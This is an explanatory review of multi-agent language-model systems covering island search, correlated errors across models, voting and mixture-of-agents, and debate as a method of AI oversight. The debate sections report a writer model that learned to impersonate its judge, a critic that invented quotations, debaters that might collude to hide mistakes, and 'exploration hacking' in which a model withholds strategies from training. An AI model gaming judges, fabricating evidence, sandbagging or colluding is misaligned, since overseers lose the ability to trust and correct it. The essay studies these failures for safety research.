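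The clearest evidence for islands comes from *feature engineering*, which means constructing useful variables from raw data for a predictive model. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reports on ten altered versions of one system. Merging all the islands into a single population caused the largest loss of performance, because the search collapsed towards a few dominant kinds of variable. Keeping the islands but stopping all exchange between them caused a smaller loss. Neither version allowed exchange between islands, so the difference suggests that separation itself helped. But the system also assigned related kinds of variable to the same island, so part of the benefit may come from this specialisation.

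More islands are not always better. *AdaEvolve* (2026) compared two islands with five on two problems, and higher scores were better on both.

| Number of islands | Packing circles into a fixed space | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.619 ± 0.007 | 0.551 ± 0.024 |
| Five | 2.589 ± 0.018 | 0.609 ± 0.081 |

Two islands did better at packing circles, while five did better at signal processing, though the second difference is smaller than the larger error margin. Dividing a fixed number of attempts among more islands leaves fewer for each, so an island may use up its attempts before its idea produces good results. AdaEvolve normally adds islands when progress stalls instead of fixing the number in advance. On both problems, fixing the number did less harm than removing the feature that gives the model new guidance when the search is stuck.

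### Tasks in which every part must be right

Isolation looks much worse in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents and four kinds of team on web browsing, financial analysis, planning and software writing. All 260 configurations had the same tools and computing budget. In *independent* teams, agents worked alone and a program combined their results. In *centralised* teams, a coordinating agent directed the others and checked their work. By the paper's measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

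*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why unchecked work goes wrong. Suppose a job has n separate parts, each agent makes a mistake in its part with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance of failure is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

With five agents and a 5 percent error rate, the chance that at least one mistake gets through is 23 percent. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the mistakes, it falls to 6 percent. This model can't explain all of the amplification Kim and colleagues report, because its amplification can't exceed the number of agents. In a real task with many steps, an early mistake can also cause later ones.

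Isolation can help when agents pursue rival ideas and only one has to succeed. If each of five agents independently has a 20 percent chance of finding a solution, and a test can recognise it, the group succeeds 67 percent of the time. Isolation helps in this calculation only by keeping the agents independent. If they all followed the same idea, the chance would stay at 20 percent. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to avoid isolating agents whose work has to fit together, but it provides little evidence about agents that are testing alternatives.

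A coordinator linked to every worker forms a star, which has the fewest links a connected network can have, so the result doesn't support dense communication either. The improvement came from checking the work, and the workers didn't need to read one another's output.

Performance depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents communicated directly with one another did 9.2 percent better than a single agent at web browsing, the task where searching in several directions at once seems most useful. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance in Kim and colleagues' statistical model, so the 17-fold figure doesn't mean a 17-fold loss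 of quality.

### How close these experiments come to Zollman's model

None of these studies reproduces the Zollman effect, because each lacks at least one condition the effect requires. In He and colleagues' task, an agent's choices determine what it learns, but the payoffs are fixed and every agent has three neighbours. Ilami and Heydari varied density over its full range but removed the noise. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents wrote proposals but never tested them. Comparisons of islands show that separation can help a search, but they don't show that it stops agents from giving up on a good option after bad luck.

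A small change to the bandit game would bring it much closer. Suppose the unknown option paid 60 with a probability of 40 percent and nothing otherwise, still 24 on average, and that agents received each other's results only through their links. If two of the ten agents tried it in the first round, there would be a 36 percent chance that both got nothing. In that case, each would have evidence of two failures in a complete network and might return to the safe reward for good. If they had no link to each other, each would have evidence of only one failure and more reason to try again.

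Language models may be good candidates for this experiment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), cited by He and colleagues, found that models don't explore reliably in bandit problems unless their prompts encourage it. Sparse links might therefore help language models, as they helped Kummerfeld and Zollman's cautious scientists. Asking the models to explore more could help at least as much, and the designer could then keep all the links.

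## Can mixing different models preserve diversity better than cutting links?

Cutting links slows the spread of answers, so it can only protect disagreement that already exists. Copies of one model often start with very little disagreement. When Zhu and colleagues drew five answers to each question, they got an average of only 1.45 different answers with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.92 with Llama 3.1 8B. If all the agents start with the same wrong answer, no choice of network will help them. Different models might disagree more at the start, but this improves a vote only if they make different mistakes.

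### How many votes a group is worth

Liu and colleagues' formula for the effective number of voters is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between their errors. It also applies before the models read each other's answers, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The formula comes from the theory of surveys, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If the voters are independent and each is right with probability p, the share of right votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, which has the same effect as dividing the number of voters by that amount.

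| Correlation between errors | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten voters to a hundred adds less than a fifth of an independent vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact only if the voters' errors have equal variances, so it is a rough guide for models of unequal accuracy.

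The formula also doesn't determine how often the majority will be right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes agents that all copy one common answer on some questions and answer independently on the rest. Suppose each agent is right 60 percent of the time and r is 0.2. The agents then copy on a fifth of the questions and get 60 percent of those right. The majority vote of a very large group gets nearly all the others right, for a total of 92 percent. Now suppose that nobody copies, but some questions are harder than others for every agent. If difficulty follows a beta distribution with the same average accuracy and the same r, the majority vote of a very large group is right only about 67 percent of the time, roughly as often as that of five independent voters.

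In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) recommends measuring how often every model in a group fails on the same question. Voting cannot produce the right answer to those questions because no model has proposed it. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, but weak models can guess the right letter. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same ten. Debate can get past this limit on voting only if it produces right answers that no model gave at first.

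### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

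Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A designer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

Models that fail on the same questions, which is what r measures, may still give different wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared failure and agreement on wrong answers separately. Both matter when a question has several possible answers. If four of ten models are right and the other six choose the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins the vote six to four. If those six split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer wins with four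 votes against two for each wrong answer.

Accurate models also agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If each is right on 70 percent of questions with four options, they are both right on 49 percent and choose the same wrong option on 3 percent, so chance agreement is 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, κ is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its first choice.

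Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity, measured by κ, rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Newer models still make correlated errors. In Chen's study of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, errors on mathematics problems had an average correlation of 0.53. By the formula, all 67 models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent voters. On the multiple-choice science questions, the correlation was 0.25, so the 52 models tested are equivalent to about 3.8. Mixed panels of models that judge other models' work have the same weakness.

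On some tasks, different models make nearly the same errors. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about shares, and the correlation between their errors was 0.96. This made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected if their errors had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every forecaster will be wrong about an event that nobody could foresee.

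### What a different family adds

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether pairing models from different families prevents shared errors. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. For this comparison, they took the verdicts from *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The table compares their results with Chen's for a group of 15 models.

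| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixture of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder knowledge questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Different families consistently have less correlated errors, but the difference is small. It also has a limited effect on how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, they both accept a false claim with probability

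p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models from one family each accept 30 percent of false claims and r is 0.36. They will both accept a given false claim 16.6 percent of the time. If an equally accurate model from another family replaces one of them and r falls to 0.26, this drops to 14.5 percent. If the replacement instead accepts 35 percent of false claims, the figure is 16.2 percent and most of the benefit is lost.

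Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly weak effect. With the first type of probe, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With the second type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs. A partner's accuracy matters at least as much as its family.

### Different words and different roles

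Much of the concern about models becoming alike comes from studies of their writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

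These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5 percent of the metaphors compared time to a river, but others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind or rule one out.

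Neither study measures error, because a request for a metaphor for time has no correct answer. Varied wording can also hide a lack of variety in meaning. In Kong and colleagues' test of very random word choice, the Phi-4 model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while the distance its conversations travelled in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. If five agents make the same arithmetic mistake but word it differently, they will still vote for the same wrong answer.

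Designers often try to create variety by assigning roles such as "chemist" or "mathematician" to copies of one model. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) compared this with using specialist models, which were versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with extra training in different fields, such as medicine, chemistry or cybersecurity. In each simulation, 48 agents judged a statement about which drug treats which illness, then revised their judgments over ten rounds after reading a summary of their neighbours' views. The study covered 20 statements and 32 networks, half of them random and half small-world.

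Agents given roles changed their minds more often, but they also changed back more often. The share of agents holding the most common view rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points during the discussion, and the effect of roles was not statistically significant. With specialists in the group, that share rose by 17 to 19 points, an effect of 1.41 standard deviations. The type of network changed such effects by at most 0.25 standard deviations. Giving the specialists roles that matched their training had no detectable effect.

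Part of this contrast comes from where the groups started. All the groups without varied roles or specialists started unanimous, as did 65 percent of those with only varied roles, so they had little or no room for more agreement. In the groups with specialists, only about 70 percent of agents on average started with the most common view. This supports the idea that different training creates disagreement that role names don't. But Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so the specialists may have drawn the groups towards right or wrong judgments. They also compared two types of network, not sparse and dense networks, so the study can't show that density is unimportant.

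Mixing models gives a group more initial disagreement, but discussion can still remove it. Shu's seven judges were all different models, yet they were almost always unanimous after one round. Combining model families was also one of the remedies that failed to broaden Kong and colleagues' long conversations. A designer who wants to use the initial disagreement may still have to limit what the agents read from one another, or take the vote before they read any of it.

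### Choosing varied answers from one model

Zhu and colleagues looked for variety within a single model. They select five varied answers out of ten, as described earlier, which changes what the agents have to discuss. They also train the agents to report and use confidence, which changes which answers the agents follow. The table compares debates that used these methods with a plain vote, across two models and eight sets of questions, two of which are parts of a third.

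| Method | Average gain over the vote, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gain over the vote, Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied starting answers | +1.2 points | +0.9 points | 11 of 16 |
| Confidence training | +1.6 points | +2.2 points | 15 of 16 |
| Both | +2.4 points | +2.5 points | 16 of 16 |
| Varied answers, with training that rewards only correctness | +0.5 points | +1.2 points | 8 of 16 |

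Varied answers helped on average but lowered both models' accuracy on the full set of general knowledge questions by about 2 points. Confidence training did better, and the last row suggests that its benefit doesn't come simply from extra training. The combination is one of the more consistent improvements over voting in research on debate, although the gains are modest and the selection step requires ten answers, while the vote used five.

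In ordinary debates, the number of different starting answers had almost no relation to how much the debate helped. The correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, across more than 26,000 debates. Both are statistically significant only because the sample is so large. This measure also counts an extra wrong answer as variety. Because the agents in each debate were all copies of one model, the study doesn't show whether its methods would work better in a mixed group.

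### Mixtures against the best model

Mixture-of-Agents tests mixing more directly, because the designer can change the models while keeping every link. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5 percent. It also reported that combining answers from different models worked better than combining several answers from one model.

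Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result. Their method, *Self-MoA*, takes six answers from the best of six models and has another model combine them. Self-MoA scored 65.7 percent on the same test, compared with 59.1 percent for a mixture of all six models. The best model scored 53.1 percent alone and the weakest only 25.4 percent, so the mixture gained variety but lost a lot of quality. Wang, Wang and colleagues didn't name the single model in their comparison, and Li, Lin and colleagues suspect it was a weaker one.

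The result held when each model had its own strength. Li, Lin and colleagues used one model that was best at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. On each test, six answers from the best model for that subject beat all 13 mixtures they tried. This approach requires knowing which model suits the task. When the questions came from all three subjects and the system didn't know which was which, the best mixture scored 60.0 percent and six answers from the best all-round model scored 59.7 percent.

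Across more than 70 combinations of models and randomness settings, greater variety improved results when quality stayed the same. But a one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points, compared with 2.6 to 4.7 points for the same increase in the models' average accuracy.

Chen found the same pattern with votes among newer models. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Chen then selected six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent and compared their votes with votes among repeated answers from the best one. Errors in the repeated answers had a correlation of 0.80, so three answers were worth about 1.2 independent voters. Errors across the different models had a correlation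 of 0.42, so three models were worth about 1.6. Votes among three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three repeated answers. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

A system could also try to choose the right model for each question instead of taking a vote. On the easier questions, the best single model scored 92.3 percent, while always choosing the right one of the 15 models would have scored 96.7 percent. Chen tested four ways of choosing, and the most successful achieved only about 9 percent of the possible gain. When GPT-5-mini had to choose, it picked the same model every time.

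### When a weaker model earns its vote

Two weaker models can outvote a better one, so they have to be accurate enough to make up for the right answers they overturn. Suppose a question has two possible answers and all three models' errors are independent. If the best model is right with probability p and the other two with probability q, the vote beats the best model alone when

q / (1 − q) > √(p / (1 − p))

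If the best of three models is right 90 percent of the time, the other two must each be right more than 75 percent of the time for a majority vote to beat it. If the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, the vote is right 92.8 percent of the time, but if they are each right 70 percent of the time, it is right only 86.8 percent of the time. The weaker models must be even more accurate if they tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

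A designer can also take two answers from the best model and use a weaker model for the third vote. If a question has only two possible answers, the third vote matters only when the first two disagree. The weaker model is therefore worth including if it is right more often on those questions than a third answer from the best model would be. Suppose the first two answers differ on 100 of 1,000 questions, and a third answer from the best model would be right on 55 of them. Using a weaker model that is right on 70 of them instead raises the group's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Using one that does poorly on the same questions, and is right on only 40, lowers it by 1.5 points. The weaker model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it would help, but the designer can find out by testing both options on questions with known answers.

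Li, Lin and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B to general knowledge questions, then added a second model. Adding Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen on those questions, raised accuracy by around 2 points. Adding a coding model that was about 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

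## How does debate used to supervise AI depend on disagreement?

Oversight debate doesn't rely on missing links or different models to keep disagreement alive, because it rewards each debater for beating the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly:

1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
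2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training makes the winner's behaviour more likely and the loser's less likely.

Once trained, a debater can simply answer questions, without holding a debate each time.

The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare everything about the two places.

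In theory, debate lets a judge supervise work far beyond their own ability. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she must also give the count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After about twenty halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems, known as PSPACE.

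### Holding debaters to their claims

A debater who switches answers admits defeat, unlike an agent in multi-agent debate. The original rules let both debaters start with the same answer, but only one can win, so each still has a reason to look for flaws in the other's statements. Most later experiments assign the debaters opposite answers.

Irving and colleagues' first experiment showed that it helps to hold a debater to its claim. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

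| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins if the liar can change its digit | Honest debater wins if the liar must name its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A debater that is lying is much easier to catch when it has to defend a single digit. The test was favourable, though, because the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them.

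Cutting the links between debaters would defeat the purpose of the debate, since a critic can't find a flaw in an answer it hasn't read. The designer can still choose whether the first debater reads the criticism and replies.

### When only the debaters can see the evidence

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters argued over questions about a long story that they could read, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 percent and of human judges from 60 to 88 percent. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Opposition is especially useful in this setting because each debater can quote a passage that the other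 left out.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Debate did better on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Consultancy is also easy to beat if half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer and no opponent argues against them.

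Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, returned to hidden stories and trained the debaters through *self-play*, in which copies of one model compete and training reinforces whatever wins. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only method they tested that showed a significant improvement of this kind.

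### When the judge can see everything

The benefit of debate is harder to show when the judge already has the question and the full answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate in this setting with programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The table shows how much better the judge did with debate than with consultancy, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

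| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing from the same pairings, we can't tell from five pairings which matters more. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

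Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the debaters needed only a one-way link, with the critic reading the proposer's solution.

People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three turns each. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but did not improve after consultancy.

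Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. The human judges still reached only 57.6 percent.

### Disagreement that training produces

Debate is meant to be a training method, and training can change how debaters disagree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. It played both a writer, which solved each problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the result without seeing the correct answer. The researchers compared debate training with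 two kinds of training without a critic.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic's effect later in training matters more than the 2-point gain. Without a critic, the writer learned to exploit the judge, and the writer's accuracy fell while its rewards rose. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the writer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

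The critic also learned to object whether or not it had found a mistake, unlike agents in multi-agent debate, which often agree too easily. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was right, but by late in training it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When a critic nearly always objects, the objection alone gives the judge little information, so its value depends on whether the judge can check it. Before Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate with long replies. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

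When the judge was weak, letting the writer reply raised the writer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply did not help.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn too. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and selecting the strongest critiques as well made no significant further difference. However, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

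One possible explanation is that real training gives the writer much longer to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's method selected from at most twenty solutions at a time, and its main experiments covered only 28 problems.

### When neither debater raises the objection

A reward for finding flaws doesn't give a debater the knowledge to find them. In many of these experiments, both debaters are copies of one model and are likely to share its misconceptions. Suppose a model writes solutions to 1,000 problems and gets 200 wrong. A critic with unrelated weaknesses that catches 70 percent of the mistakes leaves 60 wrong solutions unchallenged. If the critic instead shares the writer's misconceptions on 100 of the 200, it misses all of those and catches 70 percent of the rest, leaving 130 unchallenged.

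When the debaters agree, the judge can't easily tell whether they are right or share a mistake. Using different model families reduces shared errors only a little, as the measurements in the previous section showed. Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect these errors from the models' internal activity. A classifier that used activity from both models did no better than one that used activity from a single model, and a probe trained to recognise true claims did better than either. Their results suggest that improving the checker helps more than comparing two models.

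The judge may share the debaters' blind spot. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that a judge can favour a debater built on the same model.

Assigning sides offers some protection against shared errors. If a question has two possible answers, one debater must argue for the right one even if neither model believes it. But this doesn't guarantee that the argument will be good, and it offers no protection if neither option is right. Assigned disagreement can also fade during the debate. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to follow a consistent line of reasoning because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

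In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that more capable judges were better at picking the right side on a set of factual questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. However, they assumed that the debaters would genuinely oppose each other, which would not hold if the two cooperated to hide a mistake.

Even a critic that can identify wrong solutions may fail to persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

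Self-play can also narrow the range of arguments. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. One remedy is to train against opponents saved from earlier in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found no clear cycles like this when they matched debaters against slightly earlier and later versions. But their critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and a critic that stops changing may just have stopped trying new objections.

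### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If she divides the range he picks into ten, and then does the same once more, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right all three times.

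This method worked for counting primes, but here Bob can't work out which part to dispute. Disagreement doesn't help him because the missing information is equally hard for both debaters to find.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what each debater has to do:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few smaller claims.
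2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each of them is true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a human to check.

Alice earns a reward only if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount. In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 10 percent chance. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. After another division, it is off by 0.01. Alice can't profit from hiding the flaw because Bob no longer has to locate it.

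The new rules make it harder to defend some correct arguments. Suppose a proof has a hundred steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. Bob can give each step a 1 percent chance of being wrong and say that no two of these mistakes would occur together. He has then justified rejecting the whole proof while being off by only 1 percentage point on any step. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most

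ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. For the proof with a hundred steps, ρ is 100. Suppose instead a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of the studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every smaller claim, expects a reward of at least

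1 / ρ^(d + 1)

Here d is the number of times the debaters can divide a claim. They also proved that a prover who is often wrong earns less on average if Bob can use somewhat more computation than Alice. A revision from July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

The guaranteed reward can be very small. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, it is about 0.004, while a player can win or lose as much as 1 in a single round. Training would have to detect so small a reward among much larger random swings. The computation the proof allows Bob also grows at least eightfold with each extra claim in a division, so Alice can't split a problem into many parts at once.

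In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long texts. The models didn't learn either role reliably. The prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with the smallest model. Because the models never learned the basic game, the experiment doesn't show whether the method prevents obfuscation.

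### What the safety case assumes about exploration

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has examined what developers would need to show before relying on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument for the agent's safety has four parts:

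- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers almost all the time.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

The first part depends on exploration. Training can reinforce an argument only if a debater tries it, so debaters may get stuck on a local peak, like the agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. A capable model might also deliberately avoid certain winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, in order to keep people from learning about it.

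Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that debaters aren't passing up large rewards, but they say nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. They also have no good evidence that training would avoid getting stuck by accident. One test they propose is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward barely falls, she probably had no serious weaknesses for Bob to exploit. But if Bob starts as a copy of the same model and avoids the same arguments, Alice could pass the test despite having serious weaknesses.

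### Where Zollman's mechanism could appear

The Zollman effect doesn't apply within a single debate, because the debaters usually gather no new evidence and don't need to agree. Removing the link from proposer to critic would prevent criticism without protecting any line of research.

Training is more like Zollman's model, because a debater's current habits determine which arguments it tries, and a noisy judge can make a good argument look bad. Suppose a new objection wins 60 percent of the time, while the usual one wins 50 percent. Five critics each try the new objection ten times and drop it if they win fewer than five debates. Each has about a 17 percent chance of dropping it, but if they learn separately, the chance that all five do is about 1 in 8,000. If they instead pool their fifty results and drop it after fewer than twenty-five wins, the chance that they all abandon it is about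 6 percent. The separate critics would still later have to share what they learned, as the scientists in a cycle do.

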